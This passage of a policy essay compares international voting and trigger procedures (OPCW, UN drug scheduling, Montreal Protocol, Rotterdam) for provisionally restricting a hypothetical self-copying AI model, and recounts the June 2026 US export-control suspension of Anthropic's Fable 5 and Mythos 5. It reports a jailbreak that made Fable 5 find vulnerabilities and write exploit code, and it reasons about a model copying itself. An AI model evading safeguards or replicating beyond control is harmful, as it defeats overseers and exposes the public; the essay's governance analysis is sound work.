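OPCW members were similarly frustrated by Syria. In July 2020, after investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, the council demanded that Syria stop using them and asked it to take corrective measures, the security news site HSToday reported. Only 29 members voted in favour, one more than needed. The Conference suspended some of Syria's rights the following year, but Syria still did not comply.

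SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, describes a decade of failed efforts that ended only when a new Syrian government promised full cooperation in 2025. Syria had regained its rights by the council's 113th session in October 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

If the developer's own government refused to stop the self-copying model, an AI council could not reach it inside that country, just as the IAEA's Board could not reach plutonium that stayed in North Korea. The council would have one advantage over the Board, because AI developers usually want foreign customers. If the treaty required it, the other members could keep the model out of their markets, which would reduce the developer's income. This would not stop the model from copying itself or prevent the developer from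 publishing the weights.

The dates also suggest how long political decisions take when the evidence is good and most members agree. The Board took 16 days just to call for cooperation, about as long as the hypothetical council takes to impose a restriction, and 51 days to make a formal finding. At that pace, a council asked to vote first could easily still be deciding when the model is released on day 21. Thirty days should be enough for a council to confirm or cancel a restriction that another body had already imposed.

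### Secret evidence

Governments may show a council evidence that they would never publish. In a closed session in February 1993, the United States let the IAEA's Board see satellite photographs of the suspect North Korean sites. The photographs helped persuade members who might not have accepted the US government's word.

But confidentiality does not always persuade governments to share what they know. Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s, while states were negotiating and ratifying the convention. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments did not ask to have the agents put on the original list, because they feared revealing their intelligence sources and helping other states make the weapons. This secrecy also affected the OPCW's experts. Kelle describes how, when its Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011, there was still no public information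 to confirm what the agents were.

An AI council would receive evidence that is sensitive for both reasons. A government might have learned of a foreign model's abilities by spying on its developer, and a full account of how the model copied itself could help someone else build a model that could do the same. With 41 delegations in the room, including the developer's home state and its allies, few governments would disclose everything. After Salisbury, Britain identified the poison itself, then let independent laboratories check the result, so other states did not have to rely on British intelligence. An AI council could partly solve its problem in a similar way, by asking technical staff to reproduce a dangerous test and give delegates only the result.

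### Blocs and national interests

Council members are supposed to act for the whole membership, but they often vote with their allies. On 24 November 2026, Poland and Estonia, both NATO members, beat Russia to two Eastern European seats on the OPCW council. Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with the same military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the seats, according to *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

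If he counted correctly, the group would have at least 14 seats. If its members vote together, that is enough to block any decision of substance, but only half the votes needed to pass one. A two-thirds rule therefore protects states from a hostile bloc by making inaction more likely. This is a serious weakness if the council has to vote before a restriction can begin. If the council can only cancel restrictions, the same 14 members could keep one in force even if every other member wanted to end it.

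The election also showed that a major power can lose its seat. Russia received 46 votes, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026) reports that Russia first lost its seat in 2023, by a single vote. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, argued that a state that systematically violates the convention cannot oversee it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat on OPCW Executive Council*. This is a good argument for a body that judges violations, but a large state without a seat has less reason to accept the body's orders. An AI treaty would probably have to guarantee seats to the United States and China, as the IAEA's system in practice does for the leading nuclear powers.

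With guaranteed seats, some members will judge their own companies. The OPCW's rules for ordinary votes do not exclude the state concerned, and Russia was on the council when it considered the Novichok proposals. Under the stricter rules for challenge inspections, neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An AI council could adopt that rule and let the developer's home state present its case without voting. The state that asked for the restriction would also lose its vote, so it could not use that vote to help a competing company of its own.

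But a rival that had not made the request could still vote, and so could the home state's allies. Excluding every state with an interest would leave few members who understood the industry. The chemical industry is spread over enough countries that the 16 states in the industry seats could block a decision together. The leading AI developers are concentrated in two countries, which would need at least 12 other members to block a decision on a similar council. Those two countries would have good reason to demand a veto, and the council would then be unable to restrict the models most likely to require restriction.

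## Should a qualified group of parties decide?

A treaty could also let any qualified group of its members restrict a capability for everyone, without a council of fixed seats. The closest precedent is drug control, where votes by a few dozen governments have put hundreds of drugs under control in almost every country.

Those governments sit on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Commission's 53 members for four-year terms. The members are supposed to include important producers of opium and coca, important drug manufacturers and countries with serious drug problems. The Commission is therefore partly an executive council. It votes under two rules, one much stricter than the other, so it is a good test of how much the size of the majority matters.

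### From a warning to a vote

Scheduling means placing a substance on a treaty's list, which obliges every party to control it. Two treaties matter here. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers drugs with effects like those of opium, cocaine or cannabis, and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers many others, such as amphetamines. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) sets out the procedure in UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020):

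1. A party to the treaty, or WHO, notifies the UN Secretary-General and supplies evidence. The Secretary-General passes this to the other parties and the Commission.
2. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of independent specialists, assesses the drug's potential for abuse, its harm to health and its medical uses. WHO then makes a recommendation.
3. Governments comment, and the Commission votes.
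4. The Secretary-General tells all governments the result. Under the 1961 convention, the decision binds each state on the day it receives this notice. Under the 1971 convention, it takes effect 180 days after the notice.
5. Any party can ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision. The Council can confirm, change or reverse it, but the controls apply in the meantime.

The two treaties differ in how many votes they require and how far the voters can depart from the scientists' advice.

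| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | More than half of the yes and no votes | 36 of the 53 members |
| Effect of abstaining | None | Same as voting no |
| Choices open to the Commission | Accept or reject WHO's recommendation | Accept, reject or choose a different list |

Under the 1961 convention, controlling a new drug requires the approval of both WHO and the Commission. Under the 1971 convention, the Commission can control a drug against WHO's advice for economic, social, legal or administrative reasons, but it must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings. An AI treaty could likewise separate a scientific panel's findings from governments' political choice.

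Governments have rarely given an international body this much power. *The Forms of International Institutional Law* (Gimenez Corte, 2010) describes the Commission as holding a kind of legislative authority over states, which limit their own sovereignty by joining the treaty. The 1971 convention limits this authority by letting a state, in exceptional circumstances, announce within the 180 days that it cannot apply all the controls on a newly added substance. The state then has to apply only a reduced set.

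### The Commission's provisional power

The 1961 convention also gives the Commission something close to trigger power. Once a government or WHO notifies the Secretary-General of a drug not yet on either of the two main lists, the Commission can order all parties to apply the strictest general controls until it makes its final decision. It can do this before WHO has assessed the drug. The 1971 convention is weaker because it only requires each state to consider provisional controls for the most dangerous substances.

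Governments seem to have made little use of this power. In CND Blog's *CND Intersessional*, informal notes from a November 2024 Commission meeting, one speaker called provisional control an option worth exploring and said the treaties give few details about how to use it. The speaker estimated that the ordinary procedure takes, at best, several months to a year from identifying a drug to voting on it.

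The Commission normally votes on drugs at its main session in March, though it sometimes does so at a shorter one in December. Unless it votes between sessions, a provisional order could take almost as long as a permanent one. *Synthetic drug threats require a new international treaty*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, proposes moving the first decision from the Commission to the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of independent experts that monitors the drug treaties. The Board would issue temporary alerts, and governments would have to impose provisional controls within perhaps 30 days, while scientists completed a full review.

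### How often governments reject the experts' advice

The Commission usually follows WHO. The table covers four of its meetings since 2020, so it is not a complete record.

| Meeting | Changes WHO recommended | Accepted | Rejected | Not put to a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2020 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| March 2025 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

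The March figures come from WHO (2020), WHO (2025) and WHO (2026). Most of the drugs involved were new synthetic substances with little or no medical use.

In December 2020, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs considered eight WHO recommendations, all concerning cannabis or its components. WHO had issued them almost two years earlier, and the Commission had postponed the vote. It accepted one, which removed cannabis from the 1961 convention's list of especially harmful drugs but left it on the main list of strictly controlled ones. The Commission's *Report on the reconvened sixty-third session* (2020) gives the vote on that recommendation as 27 to 25, with Ukraine abstaining.

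If one supporter had voted against the proposal, it would have failed in a tie. Under the 1971 convention's rule, it would have fallen nine votes short. The United States voted in favour, while China and Russia voted against. Eleven of the twelve European Union members on the Commission supported the change, but Hungary opposed it.

The states that lost the vote could accept the result because the drug treaties set only minimum controls, so each government can be stricter at home. A state outvoted on an AI restriction would be worse off because it would have to stop something it wanted to allow.

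Governments easily agree to ban a new opioid that nobody sells legally, but they split over cannabis, which has a legal industry in some countries and strong opponents in others. Votes on AI would probably look more like the vote on cannabis, because a newly trained model has a legal owner, paying customers and a home government that may consider it a national asset.

### Recent votes

In March 2025 the Commission added hexahydrocannabinol, a compound related to cannabis, to the 1971 convention's lists. Every country present voted in favour except the United States, which abstained, saying it was "unable to vote", according to Marijuana Moment's *UN Drug Commission Votes To Ban Previously Uncontrolled Marijuana Compound*. A year later, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026), the Commission approved controls on one synthetic opioid by 48 votes to none, with Qatar abstaining,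 and on a second synthetic opioid and a synthetic cannabinoid by 49 votes to none each, with no abstentions.

The Commission's debate over its resolutions, which do not bind states, was less friendly. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations, reports that governments voted on every resolution for the second year running. Traditionally, they had negotiated until everyone agreed. In 2025 only the United States demanded votes; in 2026 China and India did too. The sponsors of one resolution ended negotiations on the second day, with several paragraphs still in dispute, and took the text to a vote. In earlier years they would have weakened it to win over the objectors.

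The United States lost most of these arguments and had only Argentina's steady support. It also called for UNODC, which was short of money, to review its programmes and concentrate on suppressing trafficking. It still voted for all three new drug controls, and its delegate praised scheduling as a way for sovereign nations to protect their citizens. A great power can therefore stay in a system where it sometimes loses votes, although none of the three controls cost an important American company anything.

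### The time between a vote and a control

The March 2026 decisions were slow even though nobody opposed them. WHO's experts finished their meeting on 22 October 2025, and the Commission voted between 9 and 13 March. The Secretary-General then took about 11 weeks to notify governments, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026).

| Drug | First reported | Controls took effect | Days after the experts' meeting |
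|---|---|---|---|
| N-desethyl etonitazene | 2021 | 29 May 2026 | 219 |
| N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene | 2023 | 29 May 2026 | 219 |
| MDMB-FUBINACA | 2015 | 25 November 2026 | 399 |

The first two are nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids. Some of the years before the experts met were useful. MDMB-FUBINACA, for example, was rare until 2024, when detections rose from 5 to 18 a year. But the 11 weeks between the vote and the notice did not make the decisions more accurate. UNODC (2025) gives a similar gap for the previous year's decisions, which went out to governments on 9 June. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by making the published result of a vote serve as the notice.

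Producers can also change a molecule faster than governments can list it. By 2025, UNODC had recorded 30 different nitazenes, and the Commission had put ten under international control since 2021. China told the Commission in March 2026 that its law already covered nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as classes. A restriction on an AI ability could likewise cover any model that copied itself in a specified test, instead of naming one model.

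### Faster decisions in Europe and the United States

The European Union used to control new drugs much as the UN does, with a scientific assessment followed by a vote of its member governments. In November 2018 it moved the decision to the European Commission, its executive. The Commission's act now takes effect unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority of the governments objects within two months. The Parliament or the governments can extend that period by another two months. Governments that oppose a ban now need a qualified majority to stop it, whereas before they needed only enough votes to prevent a majority in favor.

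The reform also halved two deadlines. Experts have six weeks instead of 12 to assess the risks, and governments have six months instead of a year to change their national laws. Together, these changes save about seven and a half months. Most of that comes from the shorter deadline for governments, which the EU could have set without changing who decides. The new objection period adds back at least two months unless both bodies agree early not to object, but the old vote also caused delays, so the net effect varies from case to case. Still, the reform suggests that treaty negotiators should work as hard on how quickly governments must carry out an order as on who issues it.

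In the United States, a single official can put a drug on the strictest list to avoid an imminent danger to public safety. The Attorney General holds this power and has delegated it to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The order lasts two years, and the official can extend it by one year if work on a permanent decision has begun.

Scientific advice has much less weight in this emergency procedure than in the ordinary one. For a permanent listing, the health department's scientific and medical findings bind the Attorney General, and the department can veto the listing by recommending against control. For a temporary listing, the Attorney General only has to notify the department and consider its comments. Courts cannot review a temporary order directly, although the Supreme Court accepted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a person prosecuted under such an order can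 challenge it in their defence.

The official must give 30 days' notice, which has prevented at least one disputed ban. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the active compounds of kratom, a plant that many people used for pain. After users and members of Congress protested, it withdrew the plan in October. But 30 days would be too long for the self-copying model. A notice published on day 1 would allow a restriction on day 31, ten days after the planned release.

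Temporary orders can also last much longer than first promised. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years later. An elected legislature approved the extensions, which is better than an official renewing the order alone. But each time, letting the ban expire would have made dangerous drugs legal overnight, so Congress had an obvious reason to extend it.

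### Requiring support from both camps

The UN's drug treaties count every vote equally. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses a rule better suited to a divided membership. Its parties can adopt an "adjustment" that tightens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the adjustment binds all of them without new ratification.

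The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs three majorities:

- two-thirds of all parties present and voting
- more than half of the developing countries present and voting
- more than half of the other parties present and voting

Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 richer ones vote. The developing countries alone could provide the required two-thirds majority, but they would also need 26 votes from the richer group. If all 50 richer countries wanted an adjustment, they would need 51 developing countries to join them. Neither group can impose a rule on the other, and no single country can block one.

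The original 1987 rule required the support of two-thirds of the parties, and those parties had to account for at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the largest users. In 1990, when the treaty needed more developing countries to join, the parties replaced the consumption test with the two majorities.

The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so they have not had to use the voting rule. In 2007, for example, they brought forward the phase-out of one group of refrigerants in developing countries from 2040 to 2030. The possibility of a vote may have made agreement easier, but it probably wasn't the only reason they agreed. Substitutes were becoming available, and a fund paid many of the developing countries' costs.

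The procedure has two limitations as a model for AI. An adjustment cannot add a new chemical, so when the parties decided in 2016 to phase down another group of refrigerants, they had to negotiate an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the same rule, parties to an AI treaty could lower a computation limit but could not restrict the self-copying model, unless the treaty also let them act on abilities it did not name. The procedure is also too slow, because parties must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice of it.

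### What consensus costs

The Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, requires every party to agree before a chemical is listed. Listing only obliges exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept the chemical, and does not ban it.

The convention lists five of the six kinds of asbestos. The sixth, chrysotile, accounts for nearly all the asbestos still in use, and WHO considers every kind a cause of cancer. The convention's expert committee recommended listing chrysotile, and the parties first considered it in October 2006. Twenty years later it was still not listed, because a few countries had objected at meeting after meeting. They have included Russia and Kazakhstan, which export chrysotile, and Canada, which dropped its opposition in 2012 after its asbestos industry collapsed. Some parties have tried and failed to amend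 the convention so that a three-quarters majority could list a chemical.

Under consensus, an industry needs the help of only one government to block a restriction. Even honest disagreement can keep a large treaty from acting. If each of 100 parties had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to any given proposal, and they decided independently, about 63 per cent of proposals would fail.

Consensus would be a poor requirement for triggering a provisional restriction, because the developer's home government could protect its company by objecting. The parties could still be required to seek consensus for a day or two before voting. For a permanent rule, consensus can be worth some delay, as it was for the Novichok listing.

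### Which states should have to agree?

An AI treaty could adapt the Montreal rule by requiring approval from two-thirds of all parties and from a majority of the states where companies develop the most advanced models. The second condition would reassure those states that countries with no AI industry could not restrict their companies on their own. It would also mean that most of the governments best able to enforce a restriction had agreed to it.

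Everything would then depend on how many states belonged to the developer camp.

| States in the developer camp | Yes votes needed if all vote | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

If only the United States and China qualified, each would have a veto. If the treaty also counted Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, France, home of the developer Mistral, and one other country, no country could block a restriction alone. A treaty could define the group by a measurable test, such as whether a country has a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Governments would then argue about the threshold instead of which countries to name, but they would know exactly which countries each threshold would include.

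Excluding the state whose company is under suspicion, the usual safeguard against self-interest, works badly in a small camp. If the only members were the United States and China, China alone would cast the camp's vote on restricting an American model, and the United States alone would cast it on a Chinese one, though the wider two-thirds majority would still have to agree. Exclusion makes more sense in a camp of five, where four members could still vote.

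If only yes and no votes counted, as under the Montreal Protocol, a government that privately accepted a restriction on its own company could also abstain and let it pass without publicly supporting it. If the restriction instead needed two yes votes, just as the 1971 drug convention requires 36, an abstention would block it.

Weighting votes by computing power, much as the original Montreal rule weighted them by consumption, would produce a different imbalance. The United States probably holds more than half of the world's advanced AI computing, so a 50 per cent test would probably give it a veto and leave China without one, and China would then have little reason to sign.

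Another option is to count the states that supply the chips. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI processors, South Korea produces much of the specialised memory, and Japan supplies equipment and materials. These states have leverage, and several already coordinate on export controls, but withholding chips would mainly affect future training. It would not stop a developer from releasing a model it had already trained. Including Taiwan would also be very difficult, because it is not a UN member and China would object to its joining as a state.

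A third possible condition is regional spread. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs recently applied this condition to part of an independent panel that will review the drug-control system. According to ECOSOC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs* (2026), the Commission selects ten of the 19 experts, two from each of the UN's five regional groups. The Secretary-General chooses five more, the International Narcotics Control Board three and WHO one. An AI treaty could require at least two yes votes from each region. This would make it harder to describe a restriction as one alliance's project and would give some influence to countries that have no developers but would suffer from a dangerous model.

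Two votes per region is a low threshold. A majority in every region would be much harder to reach, because any one region could block a restriction. If each region approved a proposed restriction nine times out of ten, independently of the others, two regions would both approve it 81 per cent of the time, and five regions would all approve it only 59 per cent of the time.

The earlier model of speed and accuracy gives a rough idea of how much benefit is lost when the camps block restrictions. If the group acts on day 6 and would otherwise judge as accurately as the hypothetical council, the net benefit falls in proportion to the share of restrictions the camps block, because they block justified and mistaken ones equally often.

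| Voting rule | Net benefit when H = 20 | Net benefit when H = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No separate majorities | 0.78 | 2.06 |
| Majorities in two camps | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| Majorities in five camps | 0.46 | 1.22 |
| Fast official, for comparison | 0.30 | 2.04 |

For moderate harms, the group does better than the official even under the five-camp rule. For larger harms, the group does worse than the official if it needs either set of separate majorities. The assumption that camps object at random favors the group, though, because a developer state would be most likely to object to restrictions on its own leading company, and those may be the restrictions that matter most.

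Dividing the parties into two camps, developers and everyone else, with a low regional minimum, seems a reasonable compromise. However, it is unclear whether the United States and China would accept a developer camp in which neither had a veto.

### Voting between meetings

None of these rules is useful if the group can vote only at a yearly conference, so members would need to be able to vote remotely and on short notice. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs changed its voting methods during the COVID-19 pandemic. For the cannabis votes of December 2020, each member sent one representative to the room and other participants joined online. But the Commission said this set no precedent, and its members had known for months what they would be voting on.

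For AI, each party could authorize an official and a deputy in advance to vote without a cabinet meeting. The treaty's scientific panel would send these officials a short finding on what the model had done and how certain the panel was. Voting would then stay open for 72 hours. In the example of the self-copying model, the panel might report on day 2, voting could open on day 3, and the restriction could start on day 6, which is 15 days before the planned release.

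Absences would be a constant problem. Only 49 of the Commission's 53 members voted in March 2026, even though everyone knew the meeting date. Many more might miss a 72-hour ballot, particularly small states that have nobody following AI full time. If only votes cast counted, as on the IAEA's Board, the treaty would need a minimum turnout, perhaps half the parties and half the developer camp. The developer states could then block a restriction by refusing to vote, so if a vote failed for that reason, the treaty might waive the camp's minimum for a second vote held within two days.

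A silence procedure would be faster for small states. The proposed restriction would take effect after 72 hours unless more than a third of the parties, or half of the developer camp, objected. This resembles the EU's method for new drugs, and it puts the burden of objecting on governments that want the model released. It also weakens consent. A government that missed the email could be bound to enforce the order, and its courts or legislature might not accept that.

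The group would also need to write its orders clearly. When the Commission on Narcotic Drugs first changed the 1961 convention's lists, in 1964, it put the decision in a few paragraphs of its annual report, saying that certain drugs "should be added". Gimenez Corte points out that the Commission's non-binding resolutions at the time were numbered, formal documents, while its binding decisions were vague and hard to find. The Commission adopted a strict legal form for those decisions only in 1978. An AI developer facing a costly delay would exploit any vague wording, so a ballot should contain the exact text of the order, including the model it covers, the acts it forbids and the date it ends.

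The same episode is also a more encouraging precedent, because the Commission changed its lists before the 1961 convention was in force. India questioned whether the Commission had the power to do this, but UN lawyers advised the Commission to decide at once and have the Secretary-General notify governments when the treaty took effect. Gimenez Corte finds the legal basis doubtful, although governments accepted the result. States negotiating an AI treaty could avoid this doubt by including an explicit power to make decisions before the treaty is in force, so that the first restrictions are ready when it takes effect.

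## What happens when one state acts first through export controls?

A country that is home to leading AI companies can restrict their models without waiting for a treaty. In June 2026 the United States did so with export controls, the laws that limit what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. It cut off two of the most advanced models within hours and lifted the restriction 18 days later. This is probably the closest example so far of a provisional restriction on a new AI capability, although the official who imposed it acted for only one government.

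### The order of June 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including filters that blocked many hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

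Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Officials gave Anthropic an ultimatum, which set off a series of frantic calls, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the afternoon of Friday, 12 June.

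Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | −3 |
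| 12 June | Lutnick sends the letter; Anthropic disables both models | 0 |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter | 4 |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government | 11 |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts some users of Mythos 5 | 14 |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the order | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | 19 |

The letter arrived at 5.21 pm, and Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight, according to the think tank R Street. OpenAI needed five days to stop its own model in July, although it had to end internal training and tests, which is different from cutting off customers. R Street argues that export controls work only where governments can watch a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. In this case the chokepoint was Anthropic's servers, so the order would have achieved much less if Anthropic had already published the models' weights.

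The exemptions of 26 June covered certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick's second letter did not mention Fable 5. So for several days, a few organisations could use the version with weaker safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, which had stronger ones. This makes some sense if officials mainly wanted to know who the users were, but it fits poorly with an order prompted by a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

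Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that when Lutnick withdrew the order, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. He also said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

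The restriction led to a repair, but it also gave the government influence over products that did not yet exist. A treaty body with trigger power could be tempted to bargain in the same way. This would be harder if the body could only set conditions that address the danger named in its order.

### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. US regulations allow the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to use such letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement takes effect immediately because the bureau can skip the usual step of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments.

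The bureau has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. They are confidential and often precede broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2022, for example, the bureau wrote to the chipmaker Nvidia about its most advanced AI processors, then published a general rule 42 days later.

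The Anthropic letter was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world, and National Law Review called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Business Standard, which reported on the letter after Bloomberg had seen a copy, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The requirement applied "until further notice".

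One department imposed, reviewed and ended the restriction. No second body had to confirm it, and it stayed in force by default until Lutnick changed his mind. This arrangement is about as fast as a trigger can be, but it lacks nearly every safeguard that would make a fast trigger legitimate. Adding an expiry date and a short statement of reasons would have delayed the letter by a few hours at most.

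### The legal grounds and the doubts about them

One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This rule might justify blocking users in Beijing, but it is hard to see how it justifies blocking a Canadian programmer. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter also did not identify any military-intelligence use enabled by the models.

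The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. This is the closest thing in US export law to a general power to impose provisional restrictions, and Congress gave is-informed letters as an example of an interim control. But the provision applies to technologies that several agencies have identified together, in a process that includes public comment. Lutnick wrote three days after the models' release, so he would have needed an earlier finding broad enough to cover them.

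Both grounds also assume that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but never the model. According to a Mondaq analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

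The government could answer that access to a model can transfer some of what the model can do, because a foreign laboratory can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States excludes the version that computers run. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing that version an export, the possibility of distillation may not make access to a model an export either.

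Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyber weapons. That would more easily justify restricting dangerous answers than restricting the whole model. He called the government's legal basis plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. The two analyses written afterwards are more sceptical, and both call the government's theory novel.

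Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best practical defence of the order, which is that officials should stop a possibly dangerous export first and judge the technical merits later. Any provisional restriction depends on that reasoning, which is much more convincing when someone other than the official who issued the order judges the merits.

One customer, the Californian legal software company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Legion argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to another company,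 such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The court never decided whether the order was lawful, so the government could try the same legal theory again. Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit, had good reason to negotiate because it was preparing to go public and wanted its models back quickly.

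Courts would struggle to be the main check on restrictions this short. The order ended a week after Legion sued. The 2018 Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution. A treaty that relied on national courts to correct mistakes would need its members to provide faster hearings.

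### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

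Anthropic disputed the danger and the description of its conduct. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed minor. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. It warned that recalling models for flaws this small would stop almost every new release in the industry.

Anthropic's later tests give the most specific evidence on either side. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from an attacker in China.

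Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it says the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, Lutnick's own staff thought highly of the safeguards he had treated as inadequate. In the earlier error-cost model, even moderately useful advice justified a two-day wait.

The officials' concern was still reasonable in one respect. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A broader jailbreak could have given the public access to those abilities. Anthropic says Amazon's technique did not do this, but officials had to decide before anyone had fully explored it. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range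 of cyber abilities.

Officials may also have had a reason they did not share with the company. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House was worried a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. A new filter on Fable 5 would do little about that, and the company could not address the concern if officials had not shared it.

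The government and Anthropic disagree about how each side behaved. A senior White House official said the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic said officials had given it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and had never genuinely asked it to cooperate, according to the research group CEPA. A short ultimatum could have followed hours of calls, but outsiders cannot tell which account is fairer without a public record.

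Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had argued for a blocking power based on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. The two sides therefore agreed that somebody should have the power to block releases, but disagreed about the evidence and procedure needed to use it.

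### An order aimed at foreigners

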